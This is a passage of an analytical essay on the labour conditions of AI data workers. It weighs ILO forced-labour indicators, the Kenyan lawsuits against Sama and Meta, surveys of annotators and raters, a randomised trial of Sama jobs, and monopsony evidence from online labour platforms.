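A few common practices in data work would bring a worker closer to forced labour. A vendor might make her repay the cost of her training if she left early. A platform might close a contractor's account and keep the balance, which gives her a reason to carry on with work she would otherwise refuse. Intertek's blog post *The ILO's 2025 Forced Labour Indicator Update* notes that the ILO's latest guidance keeps the same eleven indicators but extends deception to changes employers make to a contract after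 work has started. That could cover an annotator who signed up to label cars and then had to label assaults.

Overtime is the hardest case in which to separate need from force. According to the booklet, overtime beyond the legal limit is forced labour if employees have to work it under threat of dismissal or to earn the minimum wage. In the second situation, nobody has to threaten the employees, because low pay is enough to compel them. The rule would help annotators on piece rates, but a contractor with no legal limit on her hours and no minimum wage cannot easily use it.

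### Cases near the line

Data workers in Nairobi wrote to President Biden in May 2024 that their conditions "amount to modern day slavery". The British campaign group Foxglove coordinated and published their letter, *Open letter to President Biden from tech workers in Kenya* (2024). The workers complained that many of them earned less than $2 an hour, that employers had not warned them about the material they would work with, and that moderators who tried to form a union had lost their jobs. They wanted any trade agreement with Kenya to bind American companies to the ILO's core conventions. Biden left office in January 2025 without concluding such an agreement.

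Only some of these complaints match the ILO's indicators. Failing to warn people that they will watch beheadings is deception if the employer hid it on purpose. Low pay is not on the list. The wages that Remotasks allegedly left unpaid in Kenya are a less obvious case. Not paying them would be a serious wrong, but the ILO looks for employers who hold back wages to stop people from leaving, and Remotasks had got rid of its workers.

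The signatories also wrote, "We need these jobs, but not jobs at any cost." They asked for more American tech jobs in Kenya, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the work was slavery in the ordinary sense. They probably used the word to mean that the companies treated them as disposable, and the rest of the letter supports that reading.

In May 2022, Daniel Motaung sued Sama and Meta, claiming forced labour. Sama had recruited him from South Africa in 2019 to moderate Facebook posts in Nairobi. According to *Meta & Sama lawsuit*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's profile of the case, his lawyers say the adverts used job titles such as "call centre agents" and did not mention disturbing content. Doctors later diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression. Sama dismissed him soon after he tried to organise a union, and it says he had bullied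 colleagues. Sama denies the allegations, and Meta says it was never his employer.

If his account of the adverts is right, he has a strong argument that he did not give informed consent. The penalty is harder to show, at least from the published summaries, which mostly describe the deception. A migrant moderator might argue that he could not quit without losing his right to stay in Kenya. Nothias reports in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that many of Sama's moderators lost their work permits when the moderation centre closed in 2023, so this fear would have been realistic. The trafficking claim can rest on deception without a threat, but it does require an intention to exploit. According to an ILO casebook of court decisions, countries disagree about whether exploitation requires coercion or only unacceptable working conditions.

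Most of the litigation so far has been about whether Meta can be sued in Kenya. The Court of Appeal decided in September 2024 that it can. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the labour court refused to dismiss Motaung's amended petition, which it is hearing together with a petition from 186 other moderators and their colleague Kiana Monique. The judge also ordered a Meta director to face cross-examination over her statement that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators. The main hearing had no date, and the court had not ruled on forced labour. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reports that in November the Kenyan campaign group The Oversight Lab was still demanding compensation for the moderators.

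One of those moderators told the court that on his first day he watched militants make five bound men dig their own graves and then kill them. He kept working because he did not want to lose a job he had just started. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports his story alongside a newer case, in which 30 former Sama workers, some of whom labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses, accuse both companies of a "modern-day slavery regime". One says that his tasks were all sexual from the first day, although his job description had not mentioned this, and that when he protested he was told to sign a confidentiality agreement. The pleading also complains of "abuse of unequal bargaining power", which is the dependence view in legal terms. Fear of losing a new job is an example of dependence, but on the ILO's test it is not a penalty unless the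 employer used it to extract something more than the job itself.

Prisoners in Finland are a less familiar case. In 2019 *The Verge* reported that inmates at two Finnish prisons were labelling business news for a start-up called Vainu, deciding, for example, whether an article that mentioned Apple was about the company. In 2023 *Wired* described women at a prison in Hämeenlinna who read snippets of text about property developments and answered questions about them for Metroc, which runs a search engine for building firms. They earned €1.54 an hour, the same as for other prison work. Metroc had trouble finding Finnish speakers elsewhere, partly because Finnish unemployment benefits leave people little reason to take such badly paid work. People outside prison could refuse the job and live on benefits, which fits the dependence view.

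The 1930 convention exempts prison labour only if a public authority supervises it and does not hire prisoners out to private companies or place them at their disposal, so work for Metroc or Vainu is not automatically exempt. The ILO's experts accept prison work for private firms when prisoners freely agree to it and their conditions resemble those of ordinary employment. Finnish prisoners have to take part in some activity, but they could choose between labelling, other work and study. That choice supports the prisons' case, but the pay of €1.54 an hour weakens it. The Nairobi graduate earned about the same, but forced labour law gives her much less protection because she could quit.

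### What the word gains and costs

People who speak of wage slavery can reply that they never meant it literally. Marx explained how a worker differs from a slave, and Linguet complained that labourers suffered need because they had no owner. Republican writers such as Algernon Sidney had used "slavery" in a political sense long before the Knights of Labor copied them. American colonists in the 1770s, some of them slave owners, said that Parliament was enslaving them by taxing them without their consent. On this reading, the phrase compares wage work and slavery in one respect, so pointing out other differences does not refute it.

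This is a fair reply to someone who thinks critics of wage work have confused it with the slave trade. For anyone who defends a bad job by pointing to the signed contract, the comparison is also a reminder that consent has limits, as Ellerman argued.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the word itself. An analogy only helps if listeners know which feature it refers to, and "slavery" makes most people think of whips, auctions and families torn apart. A company can then rebut the charge by showing that its workers were free to leave, without answering the complaint about pay or lack of a say. Critics could also make the word less useful in practice by broadening it. The ILO estimated in 2022 that 27.6 million people were in forced labour. If the term covered everyone who depends on a wage, the number would be well over a billion, and it would no longer help an inspector decide whom to rescue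 first.

A worker who alleges forced labour in court has more to prove. Motaung does not rely on that claim alone. Kenya's constitution forbids forced labour and separately guarantees fair pay, reasonable working conditions and the right to join a union, so he could lose on forced labour and still win on the rest. Ordinary labour standards, including the ILO's Convention No. 193 on platform work, also apply to workers who are not forced.

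Data workers in Nairobi have some reason to accept these drawbacks. Their letter got attention, and a complaint about late pay and poor counselling might not have. Expert contractors would gain less from the phrase. A doctor on $200 an hour who calls herself a wage slave will probably lose her audience before she can explain that she objects to rules she had no part in making.

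## Can data workers afford to refuse the work?

A doctor who earns $200 an hour grading chatbot answers can probably skip the next batch and hardly miss the income. The more data workers who could do the same, the less the dependence view applies to data work.

Nobody has asked a representative sample of data workers what would happen to them if they stopped. Researchers have asked smaller groups whether they have other jobs and whether they need the money, but the answers don't fully show who could afford to stop. Someone who earns only a tenth of her income from labelling may need it for the rent, while a student with no other job may live with his parents and be able to stop immediately.

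### Raters in the United States

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* has the most detailed American figures. For it, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Many of the people they quote rated search results or chatbot answers for Google through vendors such as Telus and GlobalLogic.

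Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and had a median of 29 paid hours a week. Over 52 weeks that comes to $22,620, below the 2025 federal poverty line of $26,650 for a family of three. The annual figure is rough because it combines two separate medians, assumes work every week and leaves out earnings from other jobs. Eighty-six per cent of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. A quarter relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the government health insurance for people on low incomes.

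Unpaid waiting reduced workers' hourly pay. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight, but only 30 per cent were paid for that time. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid ones effectively earns $11.76 an hour. She also cannot easily spend those eight hours on another job, because she has to be there when tasks arrive.

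Data work was the only job for 45 per cent of respondents, while 37 per cent had one other job and 18 per cent had two or more. It was probably the main job for more than 45 per cent, since some people with other jobs must have earned more from rating than from their other work.

For some of the people interviewed, the alternative to data work may be no job at all. About a third of respondents had a disability. One contractor had left a job on a university campus after catching Covid three times, with worse lasting symptoms each time. A mother in Pennsylvania evaluated online content while her daughter played and napped, because she could not pay for childcare. Others had qualifications that employers did not want. A worker with a PhD thought that vendors took advantage of people whose degrees were "not viable in the job market".

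Many respondents wanted to stay if the pay and conditions improved, because they valued working from home at hours they chose. This flexibility is a benefit, as defenders of the work say, but it also makes leaving harder because it is difficult to find elsewhere.

The clearest evidence about refusing work concerns violent and sexual material. Seventy per cent of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11 per cent said they would lose their jobs if they did not sign. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying thought that if she opted out there might be no tasks left for her.

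These figures probably overstate how dependent American data workers are in general. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then distributed it through social media and worker networks. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a union's survey, and someone who rates answers for a few hours a month is less likely to belong to a worker network. The pay figures depend less on respondents' mood, but they overrepresent workers at Google's vendors and underrepresent expert contractors.

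### Microworkers in Egypt

In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) studied people less closely tied to the work. Between May and September 2024, they posted an Arabic questionnaire as a task on Microworkers and Clickworker, two platforms that offer very short jobs for small payments. Of the 639 people who completed it, about three quarters were men and about three quarters were under 35.

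On average, the workers spent 12.3 hours a week on platforms and earned about $59 a month, when the minimum wage was $147. Three quarters said they depended on platforms to pay their bills, and 83 per cent gave financial necessity as their main reason for doing the work.

Platforms were probably the main source of income for only a minority of these workers. Nearly half had another job, and only 4 per cent had earned more than $300 from platforms in the previous month. For comparison, 32 per cent of the 3,500 online workers in a 2018 ILO survey across 75 countries, cited by Raymond and colleagues, used platforms as their primary source of income.

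For Egyptians who wanted to live on this work, finding enough of it was a bigger problem than low hourly pay by local standards. The Egyptians earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly above the national average of $1.01. At that rate, a worker would need about 28 hours a week to reach the minimum wage, more than twice what the average respondent worked. Earnings also varied widely from month to month.

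Most of them also had no good job to fall back on. Seventy per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, but only 12 per cent worked in occupations that employers usually regard as highly skilled. Many were in effect underemployed graduates who did data work in the evenings.

Recruiting through the platforms creates a different bias from recruiting through a union. A survey posted as a task reaches active users, particularly those who check the site several times a day because they need the money. It misses people who left for something better or whose accounts the platform closed. It also misses annotators in outsourcing offices, who work longer hours and may depend entirely on a single vendor. The results therefore apply best to frequent users of the cheapest platforms, some of whom earned their money by liking posts rather than labelling data.

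A European survey that recruited respondents in the same way found a similar mismatch between education and opportunity. According to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, a research team led by Ter Hoeven received answers from more than 5,000 people. Many were highly educated but had trouble getting ordinary jobs, often because they were migrants or looked after relatives.

### Graduates in Africa and Asia

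*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) covers sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia. The Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, wrote it for GIZ, the German development agency, using interviews with 38 experts, three online consultations and published work. The institute did not survey workers, so the report has no figure for how many live mainly on data work.

The report describes most data workers as between 20 and 35, and many as graduates who cannot find suitable work at home. Vendors often hire them for less than six months at a time. In Kenya, some contracts end just before workers would qualify for regular employment benefits, and managers threaten to replace people. According to the report, data workers in rich countries are more often looking for extra income.

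This account is plausible, but the researchers heard mainly from people who already saw data work as a problem. The 21 experts who agreed to be named are mostly academics, campaigners and organisers, including representatives of Kenyan data labellers and African content moderators. They know a great deal about what goes wrong, but are less likely to meet an annotator who labelled images for a year, saved some money and moved on.

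*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports the results of a short questionnaire on data work in Kenya, sent in December 2025 to a messaging channel run by a data workers' collective. Of the 134 people who answered, 65 worked between 40 and 60 hours a week, which leaves little time for another job, so data work was almost certainly their main income. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540.

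Members of a workers' collective are likely to depend on the work more than most data workers do, so the Kenyan sample, like the American one, probably overrepresents people who rely on it. Fifty-one people said they had worked directly for OpenAI, but many of them may have been naming the client rather than their employer, because developers usually buy this work through vendors.

### What a job at Sama was worth

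These surveys show that many data workers need the money, but they cannot show what those workers would have earned without the job. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised trial at Sama in Nairobi, which three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran between 2017 and 2020, before the surge in demand for chatbot training.

Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, followed 1,115 applicants to Sama's free ten-day course in digital skills. Applicants were aged 18 to 35, had finished secondary school and spoke English, and about 60 per cent were unemployed. The researchers randomly offered 286 of them the course alone and 548 the course and the chance to apply for jobs at Sama's office. The other 281 got neither. About half of those who could apply for jobs went on to work at Sama.

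The final survey took place about two and a half years after people applied. The table gives the results, with the researchers' statistical adjustments.

| | Neither | Course only | Course and job referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings (Kenyan shillings) | 13,440 | 15,470 | 18,410 |
| Unemployed | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| Hours worked a week | 27.3 | 28.0 | 33.4 |

Earnings were 37 per cent higher in the referral group than in the comparison group, which got neither the course nor a referral. The differences for the course-only group were small enough to be due to chance. Only half the referral group ever worked at Sama, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. If they received the whole gain, the job raised their earnings by nearly three quarters of the comparison group's average.

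Most of the gain came from more hours of work, which rose by 22 per cent, so earnings per hour were only about 12 per cent higher. The referral raised women's earnings by 60 per cent and men's by 26 per cent. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary by a network of economists who run such trials, reports that the referral group also had 59 per cent more savings. When Kenya imposed Covid restrictions in March 2020, incomes fell in the comparison group but held up in the referral group because Sama's staff could work from home.

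After 16 months, people who had taken the course but not got the job were, if anything, earning less than the comparison group, apparently because they were holding out for office work with computers. Men eventually took other jobs and caught up, but women did not. Few other employers in Nairobi seem to have wanted the skills Sama taught, which left its annotators with little bargaining power.

Sama had an interest in the result. In *Ethical AI*, the company writes that it already knew it was doing good and wanted researchers to validate this. But the lottery makes the comparison hard to bias, and about 85 per cent of people in the referral and comparison groups answered the final survey. The larger problem is that Sama's office jobs were unusually good. Pay and benefits averaged $301 a month, about two and a half times the formal minimum wage, and included health care and a pension. The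 trial provides little evidence about platform contractors who have no tasks available, and it ended before moderators and text labellers at Sama made their complaints public.

A worker whose earnings rose by three quarters when Sama hired her would lose more than two fifths of her new earnings if she returned to her previous income. Defenders of the free-exchange view can cite that money as the benefit of the job, while holders of the dependence view can cite it as what she would lose by refusing the work.

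Most of the Ethiopians who took factory jobs quit within months, so they could evidently afford to leave. Sama's entry-level workers stayed for an average of 25 months. They had a much better job than the Ethiopians and depended on it more.

### People with another job

In Egypt, almost two thirds of the people with another job held it full-time, or nearly a third of the whole sample. An Egyptian who earns the average salary of about $195 a month and adds $59 from platforms raises his income by 30 per cent. He may well need the extra money, but he would still have his salary if he lost it, while a Kenyan who labels data for 50 hours a week might be left with nothing.

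John, from Brighton, needed the work less because he only wanted some extra money before starting a PhD. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, he says he rated chatbot answers for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, for about $15 an hour. He spent a quarter of his time on unpaid training, which took his pay below the British minimum wage, and tasks were scarce. He stopped and got on with his PhD. The platform treated him badly, but he did not depend on it and lost almost nothing by leaving.

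The same investigation, which included more than 50 interviews on four continents, also found people who could not leave so easily. An Outlier language specialist in Spain or Portugal called the work "just a desperate way to get some money when you're unemployed". Mira Wallis, a migration researcher in Berlin, said that for some people it was "the best of bad alternatives". She also described a woman who listed the difficulties of platform work but said she knew she was free.

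On the dependence view, people who do the same task on the same platform for the same pay can therefore have very different complaints. If there are enough people like John, they may also protect the others' pay.

### Professionals who lost work to AI

Some expert contractors no longer have the good careers elsewhere that made them look like the best case for the free-exchange view. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds four kinds of people in better-paid data work: professionals who have lost their jobs, writers and artists without enough work, full-time employees adding a side job, and new graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find a first job. Only the full-time employees clearly have a good job to fall back on.

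Katya, a pseudonym, moved from journalism to content marketing for stability, then lost her work to ChatGPT. Josh Dzieza told her story in *The Verge* and *New York Magazine* in March 2026, and 科技迷M (2026) published a Chinese version, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. She was short of money and needed somewhere to live when Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals, offered her work writing model answers and rubrics. She enjoyed it and thought it paid well. The project was paused two days after she started, and Mercor cancelled it within days. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. The next offer came on a Sunday evening. She accepted, had an introductory call 45 minutes after signing, and worked until she had to sleep.

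Katya could not afford to refuse the work, although she earned several times what a Kenyan annotator does. Good hourly pay does not help much if the hours can stop without notice. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, but that average can include many people who earn well for a week and then earn nothing.

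Unlike the graduates in Cairo or Nairobi, these workers may have lost their old work to a product made by the company that now buys their labor. Under the bargaining formula, losing that work also lowers what the company pays them. Suppose an hour of a copywriter's work is worth $100 to a developer, she could earn $60 an hour from her own clients, and she gets a fifth of the gain from a deal. The developer then pays her $68 an hour. If chatbots take her clients and her best alternative pays $20, the developer pays her $36 for the same work.

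Meanwhile, her gain from the deal has doubled from $8 an hour to $16, purely because her alternatives are worse. That gain is a poor way to judge the developer, which helped to make her alternatives worse. In practice, vendors usually post one rate for a whole project, so one copywriter losing her clients will not lower it. The rate falls when many copywriters lose their clients at once, as they might if chatbots write well enough for most customers.

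The copywriter who lost clients to a chatbot still depends on data work and has to take the next project, whether or not anyone wronged her. A defender can reasonably argue that nobody did, because competition is not a wrong. By Nozick's test, her old clients had every right to switch, and the developer had every right to sell them the chatbot. Makers of digital cameras likewise owed nothing to people who developed film. This argument is weaker if the developer trained its model on her writing without permission, as many writers allege developers have done.

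It is also hard to know how many of these workers lost their jobs to AI. Futurism, citing interviews by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024 and now trains AI for Mercor. Newspapers and magazines had been cutting staff for two decades before chatbots appeared. Even when a chatbot clearly replaced a worker, she may now be training a different company's chatbot.

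In the American survey, 52 per cent of data workers believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36 per cent believed they were training it to replace themselves. A single contractor who refuses on these grounds changes nothing, because someone else will take the task and the money. So each contractor gains by accepting, even if together they make their own profession worth less. Refusing would work only if nearly all of them did it, whereas Cohen's prisoners could each leave the room, but not all together.

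The dependence may also grow. Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, concludes from Dzieza's report that any job lasts only until machines can copy it, and that experts will eventually "run out of skills to sell". If that is right, the contractors with the best alternatives today may have fewer each year. Doctors have less to fear from this than copywriters, as long as patients still want to see a human doctor.

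### A trial that could settle it

Vendors often have more qualified applicants than they need. In those cases, they could choose by lottery, as the economists did at Sama, and researchers could follow both the accepted and the rejected applicants for two years. The researchers would have to record each person's total income, unpaid hours and weeks without tasks, and what the rejected applicants did instead. The difference between the two groups would directly measure what people lose by refusing the work.

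Godlonton (2018), in *Employment Exposure*, randomly assigned young men in urban Malawi different chances of a short-term job. Work experience brought large gains, especially for those who had scored badly on a literacy and numeracy test. Her experiment is a better model for data work than Sama's office, because data projects often last only weeks. The gains might be smaller for data workers, since confidentiality agreements can stop them from telling the next employer about their experience.

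The lottery alone would not decide between the two views, because the difference in income fits both. A third group could receive the job plus savings, say three months' pay. If people with the savings turned down more violent material and more underpaid tasks than their colleagues, that would be strong evidence that need was keeping the others from refusing. If they accepted much the same tasks, the dependence view would have weaker support. Researchers would have to look at which tasks people refused, not only how many hours they worked, because people with savings may cut their hours even in a job they like.

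The trial would need to run separately among annotators in a city like Nairobi, raters in the United States and expert contractors, because their alternatives differ so much. Some rejected applicants would join another vendor, which would be useful to know because a worker who can do so easily does not depend on the first vendor. The hardest part would be persuading a vendor to participate.

Even a perfect lottery, if held now, could show only what Mercor's work adds to the income of a displaced professional like Katya, not what she would be earning if nobody had built ChatGPT. To estimate that, economists would have to compare earnings before and after chatbots arrived, both in occupations whose work chatbots can do and in similar ones whose work they cannot.

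## Who sets the pay for data work?

A worker who badly needs money may still earn a decent wage if several vendors want to hire her, because each has to pay enough to keep her from going to another. The dependence view therefore needs evidence that workers are poor and that buyers can cut the rate without losing many of them.

Defenders of wage work explain pay more simply, by skill and location. A cardiologist who checks a chatbot's answers about heart disease earns more than someone who draws boxes around bicycles, because few people can do the first job and almost anyone can do the second. Vendors pay less in Nairobi than in Ohio because wages in Nairobi are lower. On this account, no single buyer sets an annotator's pay, just as no single shopper sets the price of rice.

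Both accounts predict low pay for annotators in Nairobi and high pay for cardiologists, so the rates alone cannot show who sets the pay. A more useful test is how workers respond when a single buyer changes the rate it offers.

### Three cents or five cents

Mechanical Turk is an Amazon website where buyers, called requesters, post batches of identical, very short tasks at a fixed price, and workers choose whether to accept them. In principle, no requester should have much power over pay, because tens of thousands of them use the site, prices are public, and workers can switch between requesters with a click.

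Dube, Jacobs and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018). They first looked at how long about 645,000 batches, posted between 2014 and 2017, stayed up before workers had taken all the tasks. If pay matters to workers, well-paid batches should disappear sooner. In the raw data they lasted slightly longer, probably because requesters pay more for harder tasks. The economists therefore trained a model to predict each batch's pay and duration from its title, description and other details, then checked whether batches that paid more than predicted also disappeared faster than predicted. A batch that paid 10 per cent more disappeared only about 0.8 per cent faster.

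They also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had offered workers random rates. In one, 1,800 people were each offered a single price to label an Amazon review as positive or negative. Of the 600 people offered three cents, 357 accepted, and of the 600 offered five cents, 371 accepted, so paying two thirds more brought in only 14 more people.

Another experiment asked people to think of uses for a brick. Just over half of those offered no money agreed, compared with about 70 per cent of those offered 25 cents. A third experiment had workers search pages of the 1850 US census of slaves for marks in the column for fugitives, then offered them a random bonus of 5 to 15 cents for each extra page. The bonus made little difference, even among people who worked on the site mainly for money.

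Across the five experiments, the labour supply elasticity averaged 0.14. Dube and colleagues (2020) reported an overall figure of about 0.1 in the journal version. At that elasticity, a requester who cuts pay by 10 per cent loses about 1 per cent of the workers. Employers in most labour markets have far less room to cut pay. According to *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), which combines earlier reviews of the evidence, firms can typically pay about 12 per cent less than a worker's marginal product. By the monopsony formula, that corresponds to an elasticity of about 7.

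Dube and colleagues think requesters have this power mainly because tasks are hard to compare. Workers cannot sort tasks by what they will actually pay per hour, and some requesters refuse to pay for work they dislike. Workers also have different tastes, so a small pay cut does not drive away someone who enjoys a task.

These explanations only partly support the dependence view. The experiments are good evidence that requesters on Mechanical Turk can hold down pay, but weak evidence that they can do so because workers are poor. Someone willing to think of uses for a brick without pay is probably not desperate for money.

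### Why the formula does not give a worker's income

The monopsony formula derived earlier puts pay at about 9 per cent of the marginal product when the elasticity is 0.1. Dube and colleagues give a higher figure, just under 20 per cent, because their version counts two responses to pay. Better pay attracts more people to a batch and keeps more of them working once they have started. If the two elasticities were 0.06 and 0.14, for example, they would add up to 0.2, and workers would get 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17 per cent, of their marginal product.

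A worker who receives only 17 per cent of the value of their work need not have a low income, as in the example of the surgeon in the town with one hospital. The formula describes only how the buyer and the worker divide that value, and nobody has measured what a label is worth to the requester who buys it.

The figure also depends on requesters pushing pay as low as is profitable. VoxEU's *Monopsony in online labour markets*, the economists' own summary for general readers, includes the condition "if requesters are fully exploiting their market power". Some requesters don't do this. The Russell Sage Foundation, for example, has set a minimum wage for online tasks in the social science research it funds.

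Workers can also do better by choosing requesters carefully. Each elasticity describes the response to one requester's task, but workers earn their income from many requesters. Experienced workers use forums and a review site called Turkopticon to avoid the worst requesters.

In 2018 Kotaro Hara and colleagues used records from the computers of 2,676 workers to estimate that the median worker on the site earned about $2 an hour, counting time spent looking for tasks and on work that requesters rejected. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying requesters posted far more of the work.

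### Later estimates

These results predate the demand for chatbot training, and so does most of the data behind later studies. In *Market power and artificial intelligence work on online labour markets*, Duch-Brown, Gomez-Herrera and colleagues (2022) studied about 428,000 projects posted between 2014 and 2016 on PeoplePerHour, a British freelancing site. Jobs there are longer and more skilled, and many involve design or web development. They still found elasticities between 0.06 and 0.15. Elasticities were higher for expert projects, so experts were somewhat more willing to turn down a low offer. Projects related to AI attracted slightly fewer offers and paid about 3 per cent more, a small premium that one would expect if the skill was scarce.

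The best evidence against strong buyer power comes from a site where workers name their own price. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) analyses about 170,000 job openings from 2008 to 2010 on a large platform for remote work. In an average month, 16,600 people applied for 5,600 jobs and 1,100 were hired. With so many applicants, one might expect them to bid one another down to the least they would accept.

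The people hired earned about $1.97 an hour more than the minimum they would have worked for, while buyers gained about $2.27 an hour, so workers got 46% of the combined gain. Stanton and Thomas attribute this to how buyers hire. The average buyer considered only 18 applicants, most of them early ones, and did not see them as interchangeable. An applicant could therefore ask for more without automatically losing the job to someone cheaper. The economists also surveyed 113 workers in 2023, and the answers were broadly consistent with the older data.

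The workers in the study differ from most annotators. A typical hired worker did about 71 hours on a job and set her own rate, whereas most data-work platforms post a price for workers to accept. If each application took five minutes, the time all applicants spent applying was worth more than half of what the successful workers gained.

Unpaid time may also strengthen platforms, because a platform that keeps too many people waiting might get more of their time rather than less. *Task search and labor supply in the platform economy* (Cantarella and Strozzi, 2026) uses a 2021 survey of platform workers in nine European countries, including delivery riders and drivers. When waiting for tasks reduced someone's effective hourly pay by 10 per cent, that person worked about 2 per cent longer, including the waiting. However, the survey measures total hours, so it can't show how many workers would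 leave one platform for another.

Economists do not seem to have measured these elasticities for the vendors that now supply most chatbot training. A platform like Outlier could measure its own within weeks by raising the rate for a random half of its workers, and some platforms probably already know theirs.

### Between the developer and the worker

When a developer hires data workers through a vendor, it pays the vendor one rate and the vendor pays the workers another. The best-known example is Sama's work for OpenAI. *Time* reported in 2023 that the contracts, signed in late 2021, set a price of $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. Sama said that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also had to cover buildings, benefits, team leaders and quality checks.

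By *Time*'s figures, the workers received between 11 and 16 per cent of the price OpenAI paid Sama. The monopsony formula gives a similar share for Mechanical Turk, but this is a coincidence, because the formula compares pay with what the work is worth to the buyer. Sama's price also had to cover other people's wages and an office, and the labels were presumably worth more than $12.50 an hour to OpenAI, or it would not have bought them.

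Judging by the two prices, the workers' pay was a small part of the cost. If Sama had doubled the lowest take-home pay and passed on the whole increase, OpenAI's bill would have risen by about 11 per cent, ignoring tax. That seems very unlikely to have ended the project. But a vendor that raises its price risks losing the contract to a cheaper competitor.

That risk is the subject of *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational companies. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, reports SOMO's finding that almost 500 companies collect or label data for AI, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, adds that Amazon uses 18, and that a single large client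 accounted for 48 per cent of one vendor's profits. SOMO concludes that vendors depend on the large technology companies, which keep several contracts at once and can shop around.

The dependence view also applies to companies. A vendor that would lose half its profits if one client left has a poor outside option, so it accepts a low price. Since most of its costs are wages, that price limits what it can pay workers. Dias gives the example of Google, which ended its contract with the vendor Appen after American workers had demanded a raise from $10 to $14 an hour. This doesn't prove that the demand caused the decision, and Google said it was making its use of suppliers more efficient, but other vendors would still have noticed the timing.

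In April 2026, Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract there. Workers told Arends that managers blamed a Swedish newspaper's report about what annotators saw in footage from Meta's smart glasses. One worker, whom Arends calls Grace, had been at Sama for more than ten years and earned 30,000 shillings a month before tax, about $230. Sama would have had to fund any raise from a contract that Meta could end at short notice.

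A vendor with little power over its clients can still have power over its workers. *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy* (2024) describes this pattern at Uber in the United States, which has to compete for passengers but can push down drivers' earnings. Sama could be in a similar position, with Meta able to replace it and few other employers in Nairobi wanting its annotators' skills.

Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues wrote *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2026) with members of the African Content Moderators Union, who knew which companies had changed their names or described moderation as call-centre work. They identified 17 firms doing data work, with operations in 43 African countries and mostly North American and European clients. Six of the firms have their headquarters in Africa.

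The union also sent a questionnaire to its network, and 81 people replied. Nearly all of those who gave a location were in Kenya, most had worked for Sama, and 67 had no job at the time. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 47 had earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. Low pay was the most common complaint. Fourteen of the 15 people with contracts shorter than three months had worked for Sama, which could renew these contracts repeatedly or let them lapse when a client left.

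Unemployed former workers in a union's network are likely to remember the worst, so their answers can't be taken as typical of African data work. Everyone earning more than $500 had also worked for Sama, so people at the same vendor had quite different experiences. The map leaves out the prices that clients paid, which vendors keep secret, so readers can't tell whether a badly paid worker's vendor kept the money or never received it.

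Developers that buy data work through vendors partly decide what workers earn, because they can require a minimum rate. One buyer told AFP (2025) that it requires at least $16 an hour for labellers. But a minimum set by one buyer may mostly change where its vendors recruit, since a vendor that must pay $16 anyway has less reason to hire in Kenya rather than the United States.

### The same task at different prices

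Vendors often set pay by country. Dias found a project that asked people to photograph and film their own identity documents against different backgrounds. It paid $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil, and $7 in India, Mexico and the Philippines. The task takes no more skill in the United States than in the Philippines, so skill cannot explain the difference. A client might value an American driving licence more, but paying the same $7 in three such different countries looks more like setting a rate for poor countries.

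Mushro (2025) reports in *From Double to Triple Burden* that Spanish recordings from Spain can pay more than three times as much as recordings from Latin America. Mushro, who works at the annotation company Sapien AI as well as at a university, says that customers strongly prefer European Spanish. If so, part of the gap reflects what customers will pay for the accent, not what the speakers could earn elsewhere.

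Defenders of wage work can reasonably say that pay normally depends on location. A company with a factory in Mexico does not pay Ohio wages there. But a car factory is tied to its buildings and suppliers, while annotators can send labels over the internet from anywhere, and the labels are worth the same to the developer. If developers had to compete hard for annotators, the pay gap between countries should narrow, because a rival could offer $8 to someone being paid $7 for work worth $25.

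The gap could persist because buyers have power over price, as on Mechanical Turk, or because so many people are willing to work for $7 that nobody needs to offer $8. The second explanation doesn't require monopsony and is closer to Marx's reserve army than to the modern formula. A pay cut would have different effects in the two cases. Most workers on Mechanical Turk would stay, while a vendor already paying the least that anyone would accept would lose nearly all of its workers.

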